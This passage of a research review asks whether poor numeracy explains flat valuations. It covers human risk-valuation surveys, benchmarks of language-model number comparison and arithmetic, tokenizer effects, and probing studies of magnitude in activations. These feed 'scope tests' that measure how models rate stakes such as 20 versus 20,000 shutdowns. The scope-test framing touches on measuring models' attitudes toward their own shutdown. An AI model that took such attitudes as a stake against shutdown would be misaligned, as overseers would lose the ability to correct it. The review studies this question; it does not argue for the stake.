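If people give similar answers for smaller and larger stakes because they misunderstand the numbers, those who are better with numbers should give answers that differ more. Andersson and Svensson tested this with 200 students at a Swedish university in 2005. The students had five minutes to answer 17 questions on probability, logic and arithmetic. They then said how much they would pay each year to ride with a safer bus company, once if it cut the risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and once if it cut the risk by 6 in 100,000.

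Of those who scored 11 or more, 77 percent offered more for the larger cut, compared with 59 percent of those who scored 10 or less. The ratio between the payments should have been close to 1.5, but higher scorers missed this by 0.38 on average and lower scorers by 0.57. Payments were more nearly proportional among people who were better with probabilities, but not among those who were better at plain calculation.

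The most useful result for telling misunderstanding from indifference is that test scores had no significant relation to how much the students would pay in the first place. The weaker scorers apparently wanted to be safe on the bus as much as the stronger scorers did, but they were less consistent in accounting for how much safety they were buying.

Low motivation could also explain the result, since a student who doesn't try on the test may not think hard about bus fares either. Andersson and Svensson considered this less likely because some kinds of question mattered more than others, and because course credits per semester, their measure of ambition, were only weakly related to the answers. Their design was also lenient, since each student valued both cuts in risk, which made it easy to see that the two answers should differ, and had a sheet of 10,000 squares showing the risks. Even so,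 36.5 percent showed no sensitivity to the size of the cut.

*Assessing "Economic Value"* measured a more basic skill, how exactly people place written numbers on a mental scale of size. This skill statistically accounted for part of the link between numerical ability and people's valuations, in both risky and riskless choices. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues found that more numerate participants ranked costs more accurately and chose the cheaper programme more often. These links are all correlations, so something else that numerate people have in common could explain them.

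### Cardiac arrests in Sweden

The dots did not work in every survey. For *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* (2009), Sund mailed a questionnaire to 1,400 Swedish adults, and 43 percent replied. It described a programme to place more defibrillators in the respondent's municipality. Some respondents read that the programme would raise survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital from 5 to 10 percent. Others read that it would raise survival from 5 to 15 percent, which would save twice as many lives.

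Half the respondents saw 10,000 dots, and the other half saw a table where they could look up the number of deaths in a community the size of their own. Willingness to pay did not depend significantly on the size of the programme among respondents who saw the table. Among those who saw the dots, the larger programme lowered the probability of agreeing to pay by 15 percent, although this was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The drop was concentrated among respondents with more education, the reverse of what the Swedish students' results would suggest.

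Part of this may be chance, because Sund sent each version with the larger improvement to only 200 people, at two prices. The experiment also had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether the dots and the table helped a little, did nothing or did harm. The dots showed the level of risk but not the change in it, which only the text described.

Still, misreading probably doesn't explain most of the result, because almost anyone can see that 15 percent is more than 10. Sund suggests several other explanations. The airbag protected its buyer, while the defibrillators were for everybody, so people may have wanted others to pay for the defibrillators, or may have paid for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Some may not have believed that survival could triple.

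Respondents may understand a number but not believe it. Hammitt, following an idea of the economist Kip Viscusi, notes that they may combine the stated reduction with their own estimate of what a programme would achieve, and then value the result. The formula is the same as for shrinkage, but the cause is doubt about the claim rather than difficulty with the number. Respondents can also value something other than what the survey describes. Hellerstein, in *Discussion of Session IIIa Papers*, recalls a survey about grassland birds that tried hard to change only the number of birds. Of those willing to pay at least a dollar, over half said their reason was the effect on the environment as a whole, and only about 20 percent said it was only the birds.

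Better communication can also help without making payments proportional to the reduction in risk. Maureen Cropper and colleagues, in *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions*, had Canadians practise with a grid of 1,000 squares and tested their understanding before asking what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over ten years by 1 or 5 in 1,000. More people would pay a given price for the larger cut, but the average payment for it never reached five times the average for the smaller one under the statistical models the researchers tried. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues argue that no visual aid solves the underlying problem, because a tiny reduction in risk is an abstract benefit that people will interpret differently.

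### What carries over to language models

The reasoning behind these experiments applies to models as well as people. If a slope appears when only the presentation changes, that is evidence against indifference. An aid's failure, as in Sweden, is much weaker evidence of indifference, because the aid may be poor or the respondent may doubt the scenario. A model might likewise find a story about 20,000 shutdowns implausible. The ranking task also works for models, because it tests whether the respondent can tell the amounts apart without asking what they are worth.

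Models may not misunderstand numbers for the same reasons people do. People may confuse billions with millions because large quantities seem alike to them, but the small models that Yuchi and colleagues studied often failed to identify the larger of two modest numbers even though their activations encoded the answer. For a model, the notation could matter more than the size. Rewriting $600 million as $2 per person might help, do nothing, or help only because it replaces an awkward string of tokens with an easier one. Differences in schooling and effort between survey respondents also have no obvious counterpart in models.

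Economists also had a benchmark, a ratio of 1.95 derived from assumptions about a person who has an income and can die once. Researchers who test language models have no comparable theory to predict how much worse 20,000 shutdowns should be for a model than 20. A clearer presentation could therefore show that a model's similar answers for both numbers were a false negative, but not how much the answers should differ.

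## Tests of how well language models compare and convert numbers

Researchers have asked language models many questions with one right answer, such as whether 2,000 or 200,000 is larger. By 2025 the leading models almost always got simple comparisons right, but they still made mistakes with calculations and unusual number formats, especially when they could not reason in writing first.

### The 9.11 error

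The best-known mistake is the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) traces the example to *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number tasks. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a similar case, in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, compared 9.11 with 9.8. Writing out its reasoning did not prevent the mistake, because the model reasoned that the whole parts are equal and 11 is greater than 8, so 9.11 is larger.

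Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to the tokenizer. If it splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, the model may compare 11 with 9. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen made the same mistake even though Dutulescu and colleagues report that Qwen models take each digit separately. The error may also come from text in which 9.11 does follow 9.9, such as software version numbers. The format of the prompt may matter too. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) started from that hypothesis and compared different ways of posing the same question to Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B.

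Large models probably no longer make this error. Ni states that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, still do, but reports no test of that pair of numbers. On similar questions, large models of 2025 could pick the largest or smallest of several decimals almost every time.

The original mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 would also have little effect on a scope test, because 9.9 is less than 9 percent larger. But the same reasoning would rank 0.11 above 0.9, which is about eight times larger, so the mistake could matter if the stake were a small percentage.

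### Comparing, sorting and calculating

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests. The researchers gave eight frontier models from 2025 nine tasks of 500 problems each. The numbers ran up to 10^15 (a thousand trillion) and down to 10^-14, with at most 15 significant digits. Three tasks tested whether models could pick the largest or smallest number in a list, sort the list, and say which of several intervals a number falls into. The other six were calculations, from addition to standard deviations. The researchers left out plain comparisons of two numbers because modern models solve them almost perfectly.

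They told the models to return only the answer and to use no calculator. Some models could still reason at length before answering, and the researchers ran several of them at both extremes. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows the contrast well:

| Task | Correct, minimal reasoning | Tokens used | Correct, maximum reasoning | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the largest or smallest | 98.8% | 20 | 100% | 585 |
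| Sort a list | 98.4% | 39 | 99.8% | 669 |
| Choose the right interval | 92.4% | 15 | 100% | 514 |
| Add or subtract | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiply | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Divide | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |

The other models followed the same broad pattern. Kreitner and colleagues report that a single hard calculation took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, although OpenAI's open model GPT OSS used only about 1,800 to multiply. Even with nearly 12,000 tokens of reasoning on each multiplication, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42 percent exactly right. The researchers could not see everything the closed models did before answering, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

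Of the nine tasks, the interval task is the most like giving a rating. The model has to turn the size of a number into a letter, much as in a scope test it has to turn the size of a stake into a point on a scale. In the sorting and list tasks, it can copy the numbers in its answer from the question. Without long reasoning, the models differed most on the interval task. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked the largest or smallest number correctly 99.4 percent of the time but chose the right interval only 76 percent of the time. DeepSeek v3.1, a Chinese open model, scored 99.8 and 81.4 percent. A model can therefore identify the larger number and still make mistakes when the answer has to take another form.

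These problems were harder than most scope tests because the numbers in a list often shared their leading digits. A model that sometimes puts a number on the wrong side of a nearby boundary may never confuse 20 with 20,000.

The poor multiplication scores also look worse than they are for this purpose. The researchers counted an answer as exact only if all its digits were right, up to 15. They also computed a score that reflects how many leading digits were right before the first error, where 1 means all 15. GPT-5 averaged 0.309 on multiplication with minimal reasoning. Its exact answers, 14.2 percent of the total, each count as 1, so its wrong answers must have averaged

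(0.309 − 0.142) / 0.858 ≈ 0.19

or about three correct digits. Three correct digits are plenty for a scope test. An average can hide some answers that are wrong by a factor of ten, though, so researchers should avoid stakes that the model has to calculate. "Forty shutdowns a day for 500 days" requires a multiplication that "20,000 shutdowns" does not.

Ni tested newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, on tasks from *Number Cookbook*. All of them did better at comparing, converting and rounding numbers and measuring their length than at arithmetic and operations on digits. The average gap was about 19 percentage points for shorter inputs and 27 for longer ones. When Gemini 3 reasoned at length, its accuracy on longer inputs rose from 63.4 to 85.0 percent, mostly because it got better at calculation, but its accuracy on shorter inputs fell from 92.5 to 86.4 percent. It also used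 21 times as many tokens overall.

Ni also found that skill with bare numbers does not reliably predict skill with numbers in sentences. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores on the isolated tasks but solved 96.8 percent of a set of school word problems, while Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning had the highest scores on the short isolated tasks but solved only 26.4 percent of the word problems. Gemini's score is so low for school problems that something other than arithmetic, such as the form of the answers, may partly explain it. The stake in a scope test always appears in a sentence, so a perfect score on a list of bare numbers would not be enough to show that the model had read the stake correctly.

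### How the splitting of numerals affects accuracy

Tokenizers that group up to three digits at a time from the left can split a number in places that don't line up with its thousands and millions. For example, they split 12345 into 123 and 45, where 123 stands for 12,300. The value that the token 123 represents depends on how many digits follow it.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found signs of this in long additions. They asked 2025 frontier models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, which meant its tokenizer split each number into full groups of three digits.

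Most of the mistakes were misalignments or carrying errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Adding 555,555 and 123,456 gives 679,011, but with the first number shifted by one place the result is 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, the length of a full token, which makes it a thousand times too large. Google's models, whose tokens are single digits, typically shifted it by one place. In a carrying error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry it when the column adds up to 10. These two kinds of error account for 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's.

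Carrying errors and misalignments would affect a model's reading of stakes differently. The carrying errors appeared to be independent, so a model that slips with probability p at each column that needs a carry would get through n such columns with probability (1 − p)^n. A carrying error also usually changes the total very little. In a misalignment, the model loses track of place value, which is what distinguishes 2,000 from 200,000. However, scope tests don't require adding 40-digit numbers, and the comparison scores suggest that frontier models rarely lose track of place value when they only need to judge size.

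To isolate the effect of splitting, Kreitner and colleagues trained small models from scratch with different ways of encoding numbers. Splitting had a large effect on multiplication in these models but very little on judging which number is larger. After training on the same mixture of tasks, the model that read single digits multiplied correctly 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for the one that read groups of up to three. It was also better at division (51.4 percent against 37.9). Both models picked the largest or smallest number correctly 99.1 percent of the time, and they were almost equally good at choosing intervals.

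Among the frontier models, the link between reading numbers digit by digit and accuracy is less clear. Kreitner and colleagues list only the two Gemini models as reading this way, but Dutulescu and colleagues say that Qwen models do too. If Dutulescu and colleagues are right, the three digit-by-digit models had the best interval scores without long reasoning, at 98.6 to 99.6 percent, compared with 76.0 to 96.8 percent for the other four. But Qwen3 was the worst of the seven at picking the largest or smallest number. The models also differ in size and training, so the ranking is only weak evidence that reading digit by digit helps.

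Commas can help a model that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, because they make the groups line up with thousands and millions. Dutulescu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, which found that grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic. Writing a stake as "20,000" is therefore safer than writing "20000" for such models, but not for every model.

### Unfamiliar digits and punctuation

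Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, changed how numbers were written but kept the arithmetic the same. They wrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems using numbers of one to eight digits, and converted them into 20 scripts other than the usual digits 0 to 9. The title shows the same number in ordinary digits and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They ran the full test on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

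When the only task was to convert numbers into ordinary digits, the four models were right 77 to 92 percent of the time on average, and most of their failures were in a few scripts. But their accuracy in arithmetic dropped by an average of 66 to 87 percent when the problems used other scripts instead of ordinary digits. Errors in reading the digits are too rare to explain a drop that large. The models could usually convert the numbers, and they could do the arithmetic in ordinary digits, but they often failed when a problem required both.

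Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference to scores. They improved most when the prompt included a table matching each foreign digit to its ordinary equivalent, although the models could already convert most of these digits when asked. This resembles a scope test in which a model understands the numbers but doesn't use them. The comparison is limited because the conversion test used only 30 numbers per script and arithmetic is harder than giving a rating.

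Differences in punctuation caused smaller losses. Reddy and colleagues wrote the same problems in six formats, including the American 922,436.38, the 922.436,38 common in continental Europe and Latin America, and the Indian 9,22,436.38. When they accepted the answer in any format, most models handled formatted numbers nearly as well as plain ones. Some models did at least as well with the American format as with no punctuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did badly on all the formatted problems.

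The losses grew when the model also had to write its answer in the format of the question. In a statistical model that pooled these conditions, swapping the comma and the period cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about ten. At that rate, a model that solved a problem 80 percent of the time in the American format would solve it about 30 percent of the time after the swap. Two worked examples in the prompt raised performance by 20 to 60 percent, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from reproducing the format. A scope test that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 avoids that difficulty, but the numbers in its questions can still be ambiguous, since "20.000 shutdowns" means twenty thousand to a German reader and twenty to an American one.

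The same analysis found that models did worse when digits were split into more tokens. Each additional token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.6 across the formats, which would lower accuracy from 80 percent to roughly 70, and by 0.82 across the scripts. This is compatible with the better results of single-digit models in controlled training. Those models read each digit from 0 to 9 as one token and have seen each of those tokens very often, whereas a digit in a rare script may need several tokens and the model has seen few examples of them. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier version of Kreitner's paper as evidence that heavy splitting hurts, although its training experiments favoured single digits.

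### Fractions, percentages, units and number words

A stake is not always a whole number. It can be a risk of 5 in 100,000, a 2 percent chance of deletion, ten hours of work or three million copies. The tests cover these forms unevenly:

| Form | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 2,000 and 200,000 | Near-perfect comparison in Kreitner's tests |
| Small decimals | 0.00004 and 0.00006 | Part of the same tests, with numbers down to 10^-14 |
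| Fractions | 1/10,000 and 5/100,000 | In *Number Cookbook*, but Ni's overall scores combine them with other forms |
| Percentages | 0.5% and 0.25% | No separate test in Kreitner, Reddy or *Number Cookbook* |
| Units | 10 hours and 600 minutes | A few questions in *Humanity's First Exam* |
| Number words | 2 million and 2 trillion | No separate test in Kreitner, Reddy or *Number Cookbook* |

Good results on small decimals do not guarantee good results on ratios. A model can compare 0.00005 with 0.0001 using place value alone, but to compare 5 in 100,000 with 1 in 10,000, it must also relate the two numbers within each ratio. Many people in Hammitt and Graham's survey got the ratio question wrong. Asking current models the same question would take little effort, and it would be the natural check before a scope test that expresses the stake as a risk.

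Tests have a similar gap for percentages. Ni's definition of properly understanding a number includes treating 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as equal, but *Number Cookbook* covers only whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. School word problems often involve percentages, but if models are scored only on whole problems, we can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the percentage or from another step.

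Number words could matter more, because misreading one can change the amount enormously. For example, "2 million" and "2 trillion" differ by a factor of a million, but only the word changes. A model that gave the word too little weight would respond about the same way to amounts across a huge range. Reddy and colleagues cite experiments by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which models struggled with puzzles built on number words from various languages. Those puzzles test whether a model can work out how a number system is put together, so they provide little evidence about whether it knows that a trillion is a million millions.

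Reddy and colleagues cite Bui and colleagues, who found that models did best with the units that fit the setting, such as kilometres in a question about Europe. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups magnitude, comparison and units into one category of its benchmark, but the category has 20 questions, so any estimate from it is rough.

The small models that Yuchi and colleagues studied are known to have trouble with mixed notation. The researchers also found that accuracy fell for larger numbers and numbers with more digits. Adding worked examples helped, up to about five, but all the models still struggled when the two numbers were within about 7 percent of each other.

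### The objection from mathematical ability

In 2026 AI produced computer-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and of the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics. If a model like that rates 20 and 20,000 shutdowns the same, it seems very unlikely that it does so because it cannot tell the numbers apart.

The objection is right about the simplest kind of misreading, since current frontier models can almost certainly tell whether 20 or 20,000 is larger without long reasoning. But a one-word rating involves neither the extended reasoning that produces a proof nor a checker that rejects wrong steps. GPT-5 multiplied correctly 98 percent of the time in one setting but 14 percent when it had to answer at once, so its best performance was a poor guide to its immediate answers.

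Models from late 2026 still show this difference. Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark from 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 sets of four closely related questions. They measured the share of sets in which a model got every answer right when it answered each question four times. The table gives that share for the 40 sets on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, which include arithmetic, sorting and following formatting rules.

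| Model | All 16 right, highest effort | All 16 right, low effort | Average reasoning tokens at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0% | 47.8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 77.7% | 125 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 91.7% | 65 |

The token counts are averages over the whole benchmark, and companies count tokens differently. Even so, some models clearly depend on written reasoning far more than others. A little reasoning can be enough, as with GPT-6 Astra, whose score barely dropped at low effort.

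Even a model that is right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 85 percent of the time (0.99^16). On single tries across the whole benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 94.9 percent of the time at low effort. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates overstate how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions. In the category for magnitude, comparison and units, extra reasoning raised the all-correct rate by an average of only 4.9 percentage points, compared with 19.6 for arithmetic. This is consistent with Kreitner's finding that comparison needs little reasoning, but the category is too small to provide strong evidence.

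The low-effort results don't quite match the conditions of a scope test either. A model that reports no reasoning tokens may still write out a few steps in its visible answer, which a model limited to a single number cannot do. The benchmark may therefore understate how much accuracy a model loses when it can give only a rating.

The objection also assumes that a model will use whatever it can work out. A rating question usually mentions one number and doesn't ask the model to compare it with anything, so the model can give a fluent answer without using the number. Bie and colleagues saw a related failure in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It was much better at addition than the other models, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or failing to copy its result correctly. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake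 while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

In about 8 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model had either answered a familiar version of the question, missing a detail that was different, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. A model could make the same mistake on a question about 20,000 shutdowns by answering the familiar question of whether an AI minds being shut down.

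Such errors can also depend on the exact wording. For the twelve best models, most sets with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and made few mistakes on the other three. A scope test with a single wording could also produce errors specific to that wording, and testing more models would not remove this risk if they all make those errors.

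## Measurements of magnitude inside the model

By looking for a number's size in a model's activations, a probe can help show whether a wrong answer comes from misreading or non-use.

Yuchi and colleagues trained their probes on the same kind of question that they put to the models, comparing a number such as 5.7 × 10² with an ordinary one. At every layer, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of each numeral, the first that can hold the whole number. They then chose the weights w and the constant c that minimise

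Σ (log₂(Nᵢ) − w·hᵢ − c)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation vector for the number Nᵢ. The sum grows with the errors in the probe's estimates. The last term grows with the size of the weights, which discourages the probe from memorising its examples, and λ sets how strong that pressure is.

A probe can memorise its training examples because it has thousands of weights. Cacioli fitted one with 4,096 weights to 26 numbers, and the fit was perfect at every layer, but it could have fitted 26 random vectors just as well. Yuchi and colleagues guarded against this by fitting their probes on 8,000 questions, choosing settings on 1,600 more, and testing on another 1,600.

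### Models that hold the right answer and give the wrong one

They also trained a probe to make the comparison itself. This one used the activation at the last token of the whole question, the point from which the model starts its answer:

P(N₁ > N₂) = σ(w·h + c)

The function σ turns any score into a probability. The table shows how often the probe and the model each picked the larger number, and how the model improved after two kinds of further training.

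| Model | Probe | Model's own answer | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
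| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

This is direct evidence that the information was present at the point where the answer begins but often wasn't used in the answer. If the models had misread 5.7 × 10², no probe could have recovered the right order so reliably.

However, the probe, rather than the model, may have compared the two numbers, because a linear probe can subtract one size from the other if the activation holds them separately. The researchers think four of the seven models did make the comparison, because the probe stayed accurate for numbers too close together to rank from separate estimates of their sizes. In either case, the model encoded the sizes but failed to use them.

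The probes also had 8,000 examples to learn from, while the models had one. Fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) on the same 8,000 questions removed most of that advantage and raised the models' average from 57 to 92 percent, so the models could learn to use the magnitude information they already contained. Whether a model uses a magnitude may depend on whether its training has connected that magnitude to the kind of answer it has to give, and few developers are likely to have trained a model to scale its feelings about shutdown to a number.

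In the last column, the training also rewarded the model for encoding the comparison more clearly in its activations. This added another 3.2 percentage points on average and helped six of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers, though they acknowledge that "probing reveals representation, not usage". Their conclusion is plausible, but they trained the representation and the answer together and never changed the representation alone to see whether the answer changed too.

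Two of the models, Llama 2 and Mistral, almost always chose the second number, whatever the two numbers were. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the worked example, Llama 2 switched to the first number every time, so it was copying the position of the example's correct answer.

Accuracy fell for larger and longer numbers in the models' answers but not in the probes. If the same happens with ratings, a model might take small stakes into account but ignore large ones. Its curve would then flatten at large stakes even if the model valued every extra unit.

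The problem was much smaller in larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 94 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 92 percent, though both made some errors even when the numbers were far apart. These models are closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can probe them to tell whether the remaining errors come from misreading the numbers or not using them. The experiment used a single question template and only positive powers of ten. All seven open models compared numbers perfectly when both were in the same notation, as they would be in most scope tests.

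Another result weakens the case for a scale shared by all notations. The probe that worked on both ordinary and scientific notation had been trained on both. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals explained 56 percent of the variance in the sizes of numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34 percent of the variance for ordinary decimals.

### Clear geometry without competence

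Cacioli asked how models space numbers relative to one another. He put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five plain sentences, averaged each number's activations across the sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. Linear spacing would put 900 and 1,000 as far apart as 100 and 200, while logarithmic spacing would put 10 and 100 as far apart as 100 and 1,000.

Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing at all 16 primary layers (the upper half of the network) in both main models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distances between numbers, while linear spacing explained 14 to 32 percent. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for durations from a second to a year and for distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. This spacing is not a defect in itself, since slide rules use it too.

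The models then had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 percent of the time and Mistral 74.8 percent. With durations and distances, both scored between 47 and 50 percent, no better than guessing, although the spacing of these quantities inside the models was just as orderly.

Cacioli interprets this as geometry without competence, but mixed units may explain it. The questions mixed seconds with minutes and metres with kilometres, and the models' activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the study with a single unit in that case, but did not. The models may therefore have failed to convert units rather than to compare sizes. A scope test that ranges from 20 minutes of dull work to two weeks could have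 the same problem.

The form of the question also affected accuracy. Mistral scored exactly 50 percent when choosing between two ordinary numbers labelled A and B, because it kept choosing the same position. In another part of the study, both models got over 97 percent of such comparisons right. A base version of Llama, without training in following instructions, had equally clear spacing but also scored 50 percent on the mixed forms. The spacing therefore arises during a model's initial training on text, and later training affects whether the model can use it to answer.

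To test whether the models used this code, Cacioli shifted their activations along the direction that tracked size and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In Llama's layer 5, where the geometry was still weak, the shift changed the probability by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction did. In layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the shift had only 1.2 times the effect of a random one.

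This result weakly supports the idea that a model can represent size in an orderly way without its answer depending on that representation. It comes from a follow-up test, run after the planned version failed because its questions were so easy for the models that the shifts could hardly change their answers. In Mistral, the two layers differed much less (2.9 and 2.3 times the random effect). The direction also came from the probe that fitted 26 numbers perfectly, and later layers might use size in a way that a shift along one straight line wouldn't detect.

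### Why small numbers may get finer coding

One explanation for logarithmic spacing is that models see small numbers far more often. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls roughly as

f(N) ∝ N^(−0.77)

A number ten times larger therefore appears about a sixth as often. A system with limited capacity benefits from using more of it for the distinctions it needs most, which here are those between small numbers. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, had already found that larger numbers bunch together in ALBERT, an older family of models, and suggested a link with how often numbers appear.

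Suppose the model gives each stretch of the number line room in proportion to how often its numbers occur. If frequency fell exactly as 1/N, the position of N would be ln(N), and every tenfold step would take up the same room. With an exponent of 0.77, the position is instead proportional to

(N^0.23 − 1) / 0.23

and the step from 100 to 1,000 should be almost three times as long as the step from 1 to 10. The steps that Cacioli measured were nearly equal, so the models compress numbers more than this simple version predicts. Cacioli suggests that numbers also compete for room with everything else the model has to represent.

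Frequency can't be the whole cause either. Cacioli chose 26 nouns that were about as common as the 26 numbers, and the nouns' spacing followed their meaning rather than their frequency. Cacioli didn't change the training text to see whether the spacing would change.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did change the text, though it studied a different pattern. Many models represent numbers partly with waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so the representations of 13, 23 and 33 share a component. The researchers trained small models on ten billion tokens of web text in which they had replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequencies. The waves still appeared, but a probe could no longer tell which numbers shared a last digit. For that, the models needed to see numbers alongside the related words and other numbers that normally surround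 them. Frequency alone can thus produce a visible pattern that carries no usable information, which is a reason for caution in interpreting logarithmic spacing.

### Logarithmic, linear or digit by digit

Researchers disagree about how models encode numbers, partly because they use different methods. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue for a logarithmic code. They took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten and found the direction along which the activations varied most, without using the numbers' values. They then measured the factor by which the gap between groups grew with each tenfold step. A factor of 1 means logarithmic spacing and a factor of 10 means linear spacing. The six models they tested had factors between 0.54 and 1.33.

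A second method, which looks for the direction that best matches the actual numbers, gave factors from 1.15 to 14.87 for the same models. This method is more likely to find linear spacing because it is designed to look for it. The first method also had problems. In Llama 3.1 8B, the main direction barely kept the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect.

The best-known paper on the linear side, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024), used probes that predicted log₂(N) from a weighted sum of the model's activations. This result is compatible with logarithmic spacing, although the title suggests even spacing and Cacioli describes the paper that way. The probes' estimates tracked the true values closely for numbers of up to ten digits, but fewer than half were within 1 percent.

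That imprecision makes it hard for any encoding based on overall size to explain why models often get exact sums right. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store each digit separately. They trained one probe for each digit position, which placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, with 9 next to 0. The probes recovered every digit of numbers they had not seen 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

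They also tested whether Llama used these digits. For example, rotating the tens digit of 375 halfway round its circle should turn 375 into 325. After such rotations, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases and came close in about half. Steering the number's overall size instead hit the intended number less than 1 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in Mistral. When they replaced the activation for the 5 in 5678 + 1234 with one from 9999, the answer became 10,912, which is 9678 + 1234.

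A model that represents numbers digit by digit should make different mistakes from one that compares overall sizes, which should find 121 and 821 easier to tell apart than 121 and 128. Levy and Geva gave Llama pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and it made errors in 8 percent of the pairs that differed in the hundreds, 3 percent for the tens and 6 percent for the units. A wide gap between two stakes would then protect less against confusing them than it does when noise affects only the overall size. But the numbers tested were all below 1,000, and scope tests usually change the number of digits as well. Zhu and colleagues could read the number of digits from the first layer, and that is enough to tell 20 from 20,000.

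*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the internal layout of numbers is distorted where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100. Cacioli had earlier estimated that the logarithm of a number explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances between numbers in the model, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. That comparison does not rule out the code Levy and Geva describe, which is based on the digits a number contains rather than how many it has.

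An activation vector has thousands of entries, so several codes can coexist in it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe explained 98.5 percent of the variance, even though the counts lay along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Because a linear probe can succeed whether the code is a straight line or a curve, its success doesn't settle the dispute.

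In a scope test, whether the model can tell the stakes apart matters more than the form of the code. All of these codes can distinguish 2,000 from 200,000 if the model uses them.

### Numbers treated as strings

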